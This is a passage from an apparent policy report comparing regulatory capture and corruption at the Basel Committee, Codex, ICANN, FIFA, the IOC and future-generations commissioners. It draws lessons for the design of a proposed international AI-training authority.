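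The researchers also tested whether regulators' careers mattered. On issues that divided the champions, a change of one standard deviation in a champion's position went with a change of about 4 percentage points in the chance of a favourable speech if the regulator had worked at a large bank for over five years, compared with 1.6 for other regulators. The link was stronger still after ten years at a bank. Across all issues, though, the difference between the two groups was smaller and not statistically significant. The difference could also arise because former bankers follow a bank's technical argument more easily, or because they chose banking when they already distrusted regulation.

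Haselmann and colleagues favour the capture explanation but say that their analysis cannot clearly separate it from the alternatives. Takeo Hoshi, an economist who discussed the working paper at a 2023 conference, suggested an alternative they hadn't tested: a regulator and a bank in the same country may have similar information and reach the same view independently (Hoshi 2023, *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*).

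In *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (2021), Michael Koetter raised a different problem with an earlier draft of the paper. Regulators had bargained over each proposal in private before the Committee published it. A bank that got a threatening clause removed at that stage would have had nothing left to oppose, so its greatest successes might be missing from the data. Koetter also thought that 30 issues were too few to support the paper's strongest conclusions, and that regulators might have learned something true from the banks' comments.

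### What happens when everyone must agree

Of the 30 proposals, 11 were weakened or delayed. By the researchers' count, two had long delays, the Committee relaxed two, and it dropped the other seven or left the old rule in place. Eight of the 30 proposals divided the national champions, and the published figures imply that all eight were among the 11. Only three of the other 22 were weakened or delayed. Disagreement among small banks made no difference.

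The likely reason is that one unhappy regulator could hold up the whole Committee, the kind of holdout Buchanan and Tullock expected under unanimity. The rules that survived were those that no regulator strongly opposed. An American or British regulator could resist a rule that was hard on investment banks, and a French or German one could resist a rule that was hard on banks with large corporate loan books.

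The count of abandoned proposals is probably too high. It includes the capital floor that Dombret turned against and a new standard method for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or computer failures. The Committee adopted versions of both in December 2017. Under the floor, banks using their own models must hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard methods would require, although governments have been slow to apply this.

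Hoshi also questioned whether "watering down" is always the right description, because some proposals may have been mistakes that the banks helped to correct. Forcing every bank to measure risk the same way could make them all fail together, and countries are more likely to enforce rules they accepted willingly. This is a reasonable defence of unanimity for bank standards, where nobody knows the best rule, but it doesn't explain why objections from large banks counted and those from small banks didn't.

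### A second negotiation at home

Banks that lose in Basel can lobby again at home, as American banks have done over the 2017 agreement that completed Basel III. In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 20%. The banks lobbied hard against them, and in September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official in charge, suggested an increase of about 9% instead. Regulators never finished that version, and Barr gave up that post in early 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

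His successor, Michelle Bowman, proposed a reduction. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), the package of March 2026 would cut the main capital requirement by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones. The Federal Reserve put the total reduction at $20 billion to $21 billion. Its board approved the package for public comment by 6 votes to 1. Barr, who was still a governor, voted against it and called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise", as American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reported.

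On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected to finish the rules by the end of the year. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) described the cut as a major victory for banks, which were asking for further concessions, for instance on unused credit card limits. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, alleges in a lawsuit that Bowman met the heads of Wall Street banks in secret to shape the proposals. The Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules aren't final (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026).

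The policy change doesn't prove capture. American voters had elected a president who promised to deregulate, and Bowman argues that excessive requirements on low-risk lending also do harm. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* adds that the 2023 plan was stricter than the international agreement in places, so the United States could relax it considerably and still meet the Basel standard. But a rule that 28 jurisdictions had settled in 2017 was still open to lobbying nine years later in the country with the largest banks. Britain and the European Union responded by postponing parts of their own rules, partly to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage.

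### Codex Alimentarius

The UN's food and health agencies founded Codex in 1963. Its members, 188 countries and the European Union, set limits on additives and chemical residues and rules for the claims allowed on labels. Governments don't have to adopt these standards, but since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) has presumed that food-safety rules that follow Codex are legitimate. A country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. An exporting country can therefore cite a lenient Codex standard to challenge another country's ban.

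Codex tries to decide by consensus but can fall back on a majority vote in which every country counts equally. Governments choose their own delegates and may include company employees. Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang counted about 2,600 participants in the meetings of 1989 to 1991. Roughly a quarter represented industry, and about 1% represented public interest groups. Nearly half of the American delegates came from industry, and Nestlé sent more people than most countries. These figures measure attendance, not influence, and are now 35 years old. Some industry delegates probably attended because they knew how to test food for residues.

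In July 2012 Codex voted 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, to approve residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner meat. The American company Elanco sold the drug. The United States and Brazil, both large meat exporters, wanted the limits because they would make it harder for other countries to refuse meat from treated animals. The European Union, China and Russia opposed them. A joint expert committee had judged the residues safe, but the only direct human evidence was a study of six healthy men, one of whom dropped out after his heart began to race.

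Farmers in Europe and China also gained from keeping American pork out, so there were producers on both sides, and the expert committee may well have been right. The result was therefore not simply a victory for industry over the public. The case is useful because the result changed so little. The European Union, China and Russia kept their bans. Several of the largest American pork companies later stopped using ractopamine, mainly so that they could sell to China, whose market mattered more to them than the Codex standard.

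Around 2013, Codex began revising its standard for formula milk products for babies over six months and toddlers. Health groups wanted the standard to reflect the World Health Organization's restrictions on marketing breast-milk substitutes, while manufacturers and several exporting countries wanted fewer limits. Monique Boatwright and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry had a strong presence in these negotiations, as observers and within national delegations. Katheryn Russ and colleagues found in 2021 that governments also cited Codex at the WTO when challenging other countries' limits on formula marketing.

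Codex completed the revision in 2023. The revised standard requires labels that parents won't confuse with those of formula for younger babies, which health groups had sought, but it doesn't make the WHO's marketing restrictions binding. The manufacturers, which could afford to attend every meeting over the ten years, got part of what they wanted.

### The attempted sale of .org

ICANN decides which organizations may run the internet's domain endings, such as .com. These organizations, called registries, lose their business if they lose their ICANN contracts, so ICANN is the closest of the three bodies to an authority that issues permits. Its board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee picks half of them, groups representing internet businesses and users pick most of the rest, and the chief executive has a seat. Governments can give advice but have no vote. ICANN's income comes mainly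 from fees paid by the companies that sell and manage domain names.

Since 2003 a nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry has run the .org domain, which many charities use. The registry's parent, the Internet Society, received roughly $50 million a year from it. In June 2019 ICANN removed a 10% cap on annual increases in the wholesale price of a .org name. More than 3,000 people had commented on the plan, and almost all of them opposed it.

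That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The sale would have given the Society an endowment and Ethos control of more than 10 million domain names whose owners can't easily switch to new ones. A former chief executive of ICANN was advising Ethos, and a former ICANN senior vice president worked there. Nobody has shown that either influenced the decision on prices.

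After protests, Ethos promised to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the wholesale price rise from about $10 to about $21. With 10 million names, the increase would have been worth around $110 million a year to the registry but only $11 to a charity with one address, so by Olson's argument the charities should have stayed quiet.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and NTEN, which helps nonprofits use technology, organized a campaign against the sale of the .org registry. Hundreds of organizations joined, including the Girl Scouts and the YMCA. They already had staff and mailing lists, which were most of what they needed to organize. Besides higher fees, they feared that a profit-seeking owner might give in to a government that wanted to shut down a website that criticized it. Several members of the US Congress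 also objected.

On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits based in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale and said his office would take whatever action was necessary. ICANN's board refused consent two weeks later. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would answer to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on the registry. It also found that Ethos had no convincing plan to protect .org's users.

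The refusal shows that an organized public can beat a well-connected buyer, but it took a good deal of luck. The sale needed ICANN's consent and became public before it was complete, and an elected official with no stake in the deal happened to supervise ICANN. The earlier decision to lift the limit on prices was less dramatic, and it stood. More than three years later, in December 2022, an independent panel ruled in a case brought by the domain seller Namecheap that ICANN had broken its own rules on openness in making that decision.

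### How the three compare

| | Basel Committee | Codex | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | Everyone must agree | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority of countries | Majority of the board |
| Openness | Public drafts, private negotiations | Published records, and observers attend | Public comments, but some contract talks are private |
| Who pays | Central banks and national regulators | UN agencies and the countries that host committees | Companies that sell and manage domain names |
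| Who can appeal | Nobody internationally, though national courts can review national rules | Nobody directly, though countries can defend stricter rules at the WTO | Affected parties, through an independent panel |

In these cases, a body's funding was a poor guide to how far it favored industry. ICANN depends on money from the industry it regulates but still turned down a billion-dollar deal, while the Basel Committee gave banks much of what they wanted in Basel II despite taking no money from them. Openness and outside review seem more important, although the three bodies' jobs are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

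None of the three can use force. Codex and the Basel Committee leave enforcement to governments, and ICANN's strongest sanction is ending a contract. The losing side can therefore often limit the effect of a decision, as China did by keeping its ban on ractopamine. An authority that could compel obedience would remove that option, so a vote like Codex's 69 to 67 on ractopamine would matter far more, and both sides would spend more to win it. American banks would also lose the chance to negotiate Basel rules a second time at home, so they would direct more of their lobbying at the authority.

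The pattern in the leaked positions would probably recur in the MIRI authority, and it might be stronger there because the leading AI developers matter more to the United States and China than any single bank does. Based on the Basel evidence, each government would often accept a limit that restrained all developers equally but would fight one that mainly hurt its own.

The effect of requiring unanimity is harder to transfer from Basel to a world enforcement authority, because it depends on which rule applies when members fail to agree. In Basel, a deadlock usually left banks with the older, looser standard. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock would at first leave the strict cap on training in place. But the cap would have to be lowered as algorithms improved, and a government whose leading company stood to lose most could veto the reduction.

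## Court and inquiry records of corruption in FIFA and the International Olympic Committee

California's attorney general could intervene in the sale of .org because ICANN is a Californian nonprofit. FIFA, which governs world football, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which owns the Olympic Games, had no such supervisor for decades. Both are private associations under Swiss law, which leaves them largely free to run their own affairs. Neither has a rival, so a country that falls out with FIFA has no equivalent competition to enter.

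FIFA and the IOC also earn their own money, mostly from television and sponsors, so no government can threaten to withhold its dues, as the United States could at the chemical weapons organization. FIFA took in $5.7 billion between 2011 and 2014, 70% of it from selling the rights to a single World Cup. Both organizations have let a fairly small group vote on who hosts an event worth billions.

### Gifts from Salt Lake City

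In June 1991 Salt Lake City lost the 1998 Winter Olympics to Nagano, Japan, by 46 votes to 42. It would have won if three IOC members had switched their votes. The city's organizers had heard that Nagano and other cities spent lavishly on members, and The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) recounts that they then began a quiet campaign of their own. In 1995 they won the 2002 Games.

In November 1998 a local television station received a document about university expenses that Salt Lake City's bid committee was paying for Sonia Essomba, the daughter of Cameroon's IOC member. The payments came to $108,350, according to Olympedia's *Olympic Bribery Scandal*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Top 2 Salt Lake Officials Focus of Report on IOC*, Kenya's member got about $30,000 after saying he needed personal help, and the committee gave a telecommunications firm at least $45,000 to cover the cost of employing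 the son of South Korea's member. Deseret News (2001) put the total in gifts, scholarships and cash at nearly $1 million. An early IOC inquiry counted close to $400,000 for 14 members, but its chairman refused to call the payments bribes, according to Sports Illustrated (1999).

Four members resigned from the IOC, and in March 1999 the remaining members voted to expel six more. At the same meeting they gave Juan Antonio Samaranch, president since 1980, an overwhelming vote of confidence, according to the Los Angeles Times article *IOC Expels Six Members Linked to Bribery Scandal*. American prosecutors charged the two leaders of the bid with bribery and fraud, but a federal judge acquitted both in December 2003.

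The gifts may not have changed the result. Salt Lake City won in the first round with 54 of 89 votes, and its two nearest rivals got 14 each. Without the 14 members named in the early inquiry, it would still have had at least 40. The organizers seem to have paid mainly because they thought everyone else did, much like the firms in Tullock's contest. A panel led by former senator George Mitchell blamed a "culture of improper gift giving" that affected every bidding city, according to the Los Angeles Times article *IOC Still Seems as if It Has No Clue*.

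Samaranch himself chaired the 82-member commission that drew up the reforms. The IOC had already set up an ethics commission in March 1999. In December it banned members' visits to bidding cities, added athletes as members and limited future presidents to 12 years. It rejected an earlier proposal to let a committee of eight choose the hosts. A critic quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia had dismissed the IOC's first measures as the least that would satisfy its sponsors.

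The reforms had mixed results. French and Brazilian prosecutors later investigated suspected vote-buying for the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro. But the term limit for presidents held. Although some members urged Thomas Bach to change the rules and stay on, he stepped down in 2025 after 12 years.

### Bribes for television rights

Most of the bribes in the FIFA case were for tournament rights, not for votes on hosts. Football bodies sell these rights to marketing companies, which sell them on to broadcasters and sponsors. Suppose the rights are worth $100 million, and a company pays the football body $70 million and its president a $5 million bribe. The president gains $5 million and the company $25 million, while the football body loses $30 million that it could have spent on pitches and youth teams. Honest competitors also lose, because they never get a chance to offer more.

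On 27 May 2015, after Swiss police raided a hotel in Zurich, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment describing many such deals. It charged 14 people over schemes going back 24 years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine FIFA Officials And Five Corporate Executives Indicted For Racketeering Conspiracy* (2015), marketing executives had paid or agreed to pay well over $150 million. The Brazilian businessman José Hawilla had already pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $151 million.

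Prosecutors eventually charged more than 50 people and companies, and more than 30 pleaded guilty. Juries convicted three people and one company at two trials and acquitted two other defendants. Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026) reports that victims received at least $201 million.

### How the case began to come apart

Two of the convictions no longer stand. In 2023 a jury convicted Hernan Lopez, a former Fox executive, and Full Play, an Argentine marketing company. The trial judge, Pamela Chen, then acquitted them because she doubted that American fraud law covered this kind of bribery abroad. An appeals court restored the convictions in July 2025, and the defendants asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

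In December 2025 the Trump administration told the Supreme Court that it wanted to drop the case. The court set aside the appeals ruling in January 2026. Chen asked the government for its reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in *United States v. Hernan Lopez and Full Play Group* (2026) that it had decided to spend no more resources on these two convictions, but it didn't concede that they were mistaken. Chen concluded that she had little authority to object, and dismissed the charges on 27 May 2026, exactly 11 years after the raid.

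The administration asked to dismiss the case a month after FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, visited Donald Trump at the White House, and days after FIFA gave Trump its first Peace Prize. The Brooklyn prosecutors who had brought the case objected. Nobody has shown that Infantino asked for the dismissal, though this looks bad. Bloomberg Government's *US Attorney Dropped FIFA Bribery Case at Trump Official’s Behest* gives another motive: the Justice Department's leaders feared the Supreme Court would take the case and narrow the fraud law for everyone.

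Five former officials then asked Chen to cancel their convictions too, and the Justice Department opposed their requests in August. The journalist Ken Bensinger, quoted in La Teja's *Eduardo Li recibe noticias sobre la petición que hizo* (2026), estimated that the five wanted about $17.5 million back. If they win, dozens of others could try the same. Prosecutors have said they intend to offer Full Play's owners agreements that would let them avoid trial, according to Law360's *DPAs At Hand For Argentine Media Co. Bosses In FIFA Case*.

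### One vote and one grant for each country

FIFA's ordinary, legal spending explains more about who runs it than bribery does. Each of its 211 national associations has one vote for president, so San Marino's vote counts as much as Spain's. Each also receives the same basic development grant.

Infantino won his first election in 2016 by 115 votes to 88 after promising larger grants. He says the grants have since grown from $1 million to a proposed $25 million per association. According to The Siasat Daily's *FIFA proposes USD 6.35 bn football development fund for 2027-30* (2026), FIFA had planned to give each association $10 million for 2027 to 2030 before it proposed the increase in October 2026. The extra $15 million for each of 211 associations comes to about $3.2 billion. The congress that must approve this money will meet in Rabat in March 2027 and will also vote on whether Infantino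 gets another term.

Over four years, $25 million is about $700 per resident of San Marino and less than two cents per resident of India. As with Japan's aid to small members of the whaling commission, a promise of equal sums has the most effect in countries with small populations. Liputan 6's *Gianni Infantino Umumkan Rencana Dana FIFA Naik Jadi 25 Juta Dolar AS* (2026) reported that at an African football congress in November, the head of the continent's confederation welcomed the plan and pledged the support of all 54 member associations.

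Infantino argues in his defence that the money belongs to the associations and that the 2026 World Cup earned far more than expected. Goal's *Gianni Infantino issues public apology* reports that FIFA also promises strict controls on how they spend it. Many associations can't afford decent pitches or youth teams, and a president who sincerely wanted to help them would also raise the grants. But voters can't easily tell this president from one who wants to stay in office, and they may not care. A challenger can promise the same sum, but only the incumbent can already be preparing to pay it.

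FIFA's presidents tend to stay in office for a long time, as Michels's iron law would predict. João Havelange served 24 years and Sepp Blatter 17. In 2016 FIFA adopted a limit of three four-year terms. Six years later its Council decided that Gianni Infantino's first three years didn't count toward the limit, because he was completing Blatter's term. According to Fakti.bg's *Infantino faces three rivals for FIFA presidency*, Miguel Maduro, a former head of FIFA's governance committee, says that the statutes forbid another term. If Infantino wins the March election, he could stay until 2031.

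Maduro lost his post in 2017, soon after his committee barred a Russian deputy prime minister from the FIFA Council. FIFA also replaced its chief ethics investigator and its chief ethics judge, who said that hundreds of cases were pending. FIFA replied that their terms had ended and that it wanted members from more parts of the world. Even if that is true, an investigator who needs the leadership's support for another term has a reason to treat it leniently.

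### How many votes a bidder has to buy

Until 2010, FIFA's 24-member executive committee chose the hosts of the men's World Cup. That year it had 22 voters, because FIFA had suspended two members after undercover reporters filmed them discussing money. The committee chose Russia for 2018 and Qatar for 2022. American prosecutors later alleged that several of the voters had taken bribes for their votes. Both countries deny paying bribes. FIFA has since given the final choice to its whole congress.

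Prosecutors also accused Jack Warner, a FIFA vice-president from Trinidad, of accepting $10 million to vote for South Africa as host of the 2010 tournament. He denies it and has never stood trial. The table is for a hypothetical bidder that must buy every vote at that price. The 1% chance that each bribe becomes public is an arbitrary assumption.

| Who decides | Voters | Votes needed | Cost | Chance of exposure |
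|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive committee in 2010 | 22 | 12 | $120 million | 11% |
| Council in 2026 | 37 | 19 | $190 million | 17% |
| Congress | 211 | 106 | $1.06 billion | 66% |

A real bidder usually has some honest support and needs to buy only enough votes to reach a majority. South Africa beat Morocco by 14 votes to 10, so three changed votes would have reversed the result. At Warner's alleged price, those three votes would have cost $30 million.

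The larger vote also has weaknesses. Officials from very small associations may accept much less than $10 million, and some follow their confederation's leaders, so a bidder could bribe a handful of people instead of 106. Africa, Asia and South America together have 110 votes, enough to elect a president without any from Europe, though their associations don't all vote alike. Japan belongs to the Asian confederation, which supports Infantino, but *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers* (Gallagher, 2026) lists Japan's Kohzo Tashima as one of his two opponents.

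### The reforms and the 2034 World Cup

The 2016 reforms also separated the Council's political work from the staff's daily business and required FIFA to publish its leaders' pay. The congress first chose a host under the new voting rule in 2018, when a joint bid by the United States, Canada and Mexico beat Morocco by 134 votes to 65. This was probably FIFA's fairest choice of host in years, because both bidders had published their plans and FIFA published how each association voted.

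The congress had no such choice for 2034. In October 2023 the Council backed a plan to spread the 2030 tournament over Europe, Africa and South America. Because FIFA rotates the World Cup among continents, only countries in Asia and Oceania could then bid for 2034, and they had less than four weeks to declare an interest. Saudi Arabia did so on the day of the Council's decision. Australia decided against bidding just before the deadline. In December 2024 the congress approved the hosts of both tournaments together, by applause.

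FIFA points out that all six confederations sit on the Council and agreed to the plan. Its published evaluation gave the Saudi bid a very high score, and it argues that the tournament can encourage social change. Human rights groups object that FIFA did too little to protect the migrant workers who will build the stadiums. Norway's football association complained that the process gave members no real choice. Critics note that the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, had become a major FIFA sponsor that April.

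Nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia paid for votes, and it had no need to because it was the only bidder. The reform had made the final vote much harder to buy, but the 37-member Council still decided who could bid. An AI authority could have the same weakness if all its members voted on exemptions but a small committee wrote the rules on who may apply.

### Who found out

Outsiders exposed both scandals. A television station received the document about Sonia Essomba, and an IOC member, Marc Hodler, then told reporters that members' votes were for sale. Reporters wrote about corruption in FIFA for years and met what Fortune (2015) called increasingly brazen denials. American authorities could act because the confederation for North and Central America and the Caribbean had its headquarters in the United States. Its former general secretary, Charles Blazer, had also evaded American income tax.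 He pleaded guilty in 2013 and helped investigators.

Switzerland, where FIFA is based, was a less reliable check. Its attorney general, Michael Lauber, held unrecorded meetings with Infantino. Lauber resigned in 2020 after a court found that he had concealed one of them and misled his investigators. Special prosecutors examined Infantino's part in the meetings and closed the case in 2023 without charges.

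In July 2026 FIFA's members and staff, without waiting for prosecutors, stopped Infantino's plan to sell investors a 20% stake, for $4.2 billion, in a company that would run the World Cup. FIFA's chief operating officer said that the staff had been deceived and called the sale "the project of one person", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). UEFA, the European confederation, threatened a boycott, and Infantino dropped the plan within days. He apologized and kept his job. UEFA's lawyers say that the price was too low and that FIFA held no open bidding, according to FOX 29's *UEFA prepares criminal complaint against FIFA’s Infantino* (2026), but no court has ruled on these claims.

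UEFA had unusual power because a World Cup without European teams would be worth far less. In an AI authority, only the countries with most of the chips could gain similar power by threatening to withdraw.

Prosecutors would find it harder to investigate an AI authority than FIFA. Swiss police could arrest football officials in a hotel because those officials worked for private associations. Treaties usually give the staff of international bodies immunity for their official acts. Without it, a government hiding chips could arrest the inspectors who came to look for them. The authority's founders could let an independent judge lift this immunity in corruption cases. Journalists would also find it harder to report on the authority, because a leaked document might be a state secret and publishing it a crime.

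That leaves the member governments and their intelligence services, which would probably watch an AI authority much more closely than they watched FIFA, because a corrupt sports official can't endanger a country. FIFA also suspends national associations whose governments interfere with them, which discourages governments from investigating. So bribery on that scale might not last 24 years in a security body. But a spy agency that caught an inspector taking bribes wouldn't have to tell anyone, and might gain more by blackmailing the inspector.

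## The record of institutions for future generations and unorganized populations

UEFA could threaten to boycott the World Cup, and the charities with .org addresses had mailing lists and sympathetic politicians. By contrast, people who will live in 2150 can't vote, pay, threaten or testify, so no official has a reason to please them. Yet they may have more at stake in a rule against human extinction than anyone alive.

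Some living people have almost as little say as future generations. A refugee who earns $2 a day won't hire a lawyer in Geneva to fight a rule that costs $5 a year, and no other refugee has a large enough stake to pay for everyone, so Olson's free-rider argument applies. A stateless person also has no government that might object. But outsiders can help these people organize. The Self Employed Women's Association, a trade union of poor women in India, helped win a 1996 international convention on the rights of people who work from home, though few governments have ratified it. The union's members can also complain when it misrepresents them. Nobody can organize people who don't exist yet, so someone else has to speak for them without instructions.

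### Who writes to regulators

In *Who Mobilizes*, Pagliari and Young (2012) classified 13,466 letters that 58 public bodies received about their proposed rules between 1997 and 2012. Most of the data came from the United States, but the recipients included the Basel Committee. The table shows who wrote about financial rules before and after the crisis of September 2008.

| Sender | Before | After | Whole period |
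|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 91.6% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Non-governmental organizations | 2.3% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Research institutions | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Trade unions | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Consumer groups | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Businesses sent about 76 letters for every one from a consumer group. The crisis drew in more unions and campaigners, but the consumer groups' share fell. In agriculture, energy, telecoms and health, consumer groups sent between 0.7% and 1.8% of the letters.

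Counting letters doesn't measure influence, since one letter from a consumer federation may represent millions of people. The business letters also came from varied sources. More than half of those about finance came from companies the rule didn't directly target, and a quarter came from outside finance.

Pagliari and Young doubt that this variety protects the public, because companies that borrow from banks often share the banks' dislike of strict rules. Before the Basel III agreement, the banks' main lobby claimed the agreement would cost the wider economy up to eight times what the Basel Committee had estimated. AI developers could find similar allies among the hospitals and software companies that rent their models.

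Pagliari and Young suggest subsidizing consumer groups, sharing regulators' data with outsiders and asking independent experts to estimate what a rule would cost. A world authority could do the same for poor and stateless people, and AI may make it cheaper for them to organize. Several countries have appointed an official to speak for future generations.

### Israel's power to delay

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had advised the Knesset's constitution committee, was the only person to hold the post. The law required the Knesset to send him every bill. If he thought a bill was important to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debates and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. A summary of his opinion then went to the whole Knesset with the bill. He could demand documents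 from ministries and state companies, but a minister could withhold them on security grounds.

The law didn't give him a veto. However, he claimed the right to give an opinion even when the Knesset faced a legal deadline, which in effect let him block laws (Krajnyák, *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, 2023). He rarely used this power openly and instead applied pressure behind the scenes, because delays risked, in his words, "drawing antagonism from all sides" (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017).

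That makes his results hard to trace. An early account by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations mentions that he sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law and promoted bills to protect the coast and the environment, but it doesn't establish what would have happened without him.

The Knesset abolished the commission after Shoham's term ended in 2006. Members objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it hadn't separated giving facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The complaint was reasonable, since voters elect legislators to make such judgements and had not elected Shoham.

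### Hungary's demoted ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2007, and the first, Sándor Fülöp, soon had a staff of about 40. He could tell polluters to stop, ask a court to make them, and challenge laws before the Constitutional Court. According to Krajnyák, he seldom used his powers against polluters, partly because that seemed to be the job of the government's environmental agencies.

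In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution that mentioned future generations several times, as Fülöp had urged. The same reform abolished his separate office, and from January 2012 he was one of two deputies to a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. A deputy can propose an investigation or a case before the Constitutional Court, but the commissioner decides whether to start it. The deputy also cannot take polluters to court.

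Fülöp had asked the Constitutional Court to review the merger. When his office ceased to exist, the case passed to the new commissioner, who didn't pursue it. The court rejected the case. Fülöp resigned in August 2012, as the International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office* (2012) reported. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page from the merged office (AJBH), attributes his resignation to the changes.

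Supporters of the merger argued that separate ombudsmen might interpret the law differently and conflict with one another. The deputies later gained some powers and staff, and their work still produced results. In 2018 the Constitutional Court rejected rules that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells, after the president challenged them using the deputy's arguments.

But a deputy depends on their superior. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, wrote that the governing majority had weakened the commissioner's independence. It also cited an international review body's finding that the commissioner's conduct compromised compliance with UN principles for such offices.

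### Wales's adviser

A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who has about 20 staff and mainly gives advice. The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body, which must provide evidence and reply to the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

By March 2026 commissioners had completed only two reviews, according to *Fit for the Future* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, has since begun a third, Project Ynni, according to Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026). A commissioner quoted by the Caerphilly Observer understood that citizens had brought few cases under the law and that no court had allowed any to proceed.

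The best-known decision linked to the law came in June 2019, when Wales's first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport. The inspector who ran the public inquiry had concluded that the road was in the public interest. Walker says the law helped protect natural habitats, as reported by Emily Price in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. But the road's cost had also risen to more than £1.6 billion, which might have been reason enough to cancel it.

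In November 2026 Walker asked the government to stop approving AI data centres until it had issued national guidance. Stephen Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* reports that in a poll Walker commissioned, 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on resources like water and energy. Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* reports that on 2 December the government announced it was discussing another data centre, at a former coal mine. Ministers may still agree to the pause, but the law doesn't require them to wait.

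The Senedd committee found that the law had mixed results and reported repeated criticism of its "lack of teeth". Ministers also control the commissioner's budget, and new accounting rules prevent him from saving money for reviews. The committee wanted the next government to consider having parliament appoint and fund commissioners and letting them start court cases. The government is more satisfied. It said in a written answer, Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), that the reviews had changed how public bodies work and that the commissioner had helped bring about a new duty on responsible public purchasing.

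Two researchers who gave evidence to the committee cited Israel as a warning against giving commissioners too much power. Israel's commissioner could obstruct legislation and the office lasted one term, while Wales's commissioner can mostly be ignored and the office has lasted ten years. The record suggests that a legislature will more easily tolerate an office that doesn't obstruct it, but three countries are too few to prove that strong offices don't survive, especially since Hungary merged other ombudsmen at the same time.

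### The UN declaration

In 2013 the UN Secretary-General proposed a High Commissioner for Future Generations, but ten years later governments had not created one. In September 2024 they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations together with a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits governments to take future people's interests into account, but it isn't legally binding. They plan to review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

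The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) claims some of the credit for the declaration on Wales' behalf. The declaration noted a proposal for a UN special envoy, but reports from 2026 disagree about whether the post exists. Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* says the UN has "proposed" it, while Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* says the UN has "created" it. Either way, an envoy would have no vote on what governments decide.

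### Who can contradict a proxy?

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks the people of today's Wales for their bold choices and says, "Because of you, Cymru is top of the world." The foreword is harmless, but a real child in 2050 might be less grateful. A reader commenting on Emily Price's article about the motorway claims that future generations want jobs as much as green space, but neither the reader nor the commissioner can ask them.

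A company could take advantage of this. A developer that wanted an exemption could pay for research suggesting that future patients would want the medicines its model might discover. The owner of an existing model could pay for research suggesting that those patients would prefer a lower cap on new models. If the proxy agreed with either company, that company would gain a respectable ally, much as Yandle's bootleggers did in the Baptists. Governments could also appoint a proxy who already shared their views, and the people the proxy represents could never vote to replace that appointee.

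Critics of the Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices complained of interference, dependence or weakness, not of control by companies. This is only slightly reassuring, because companies have little reason to capture an adviser whom ministers can ignore. They would have much more reason to capture a proxy who could block a training permit worth billions.

However, some claims about future people are more reliable than others. Krajnyák quotes New Zealand's environment commissioner, who argued in 2002 that future people's particular wants are hard to predict but that they will need food, clean water and energy. A proxy can speak with similar confidence about their need for a habitable planet, but not about how much economic growth they would give up to reduce a small risk.

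Philosophers raise a further difficulty, the non-identity problem. A major policy changes who meets whom and so which children are born, so people born as a result can't easily claim that it made them worse off. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, defends offices for future generations against this objection and the problem of ignorance. He would let these offices propose laws but not delay or block them, to keep the offices' influence democratically legitimate.

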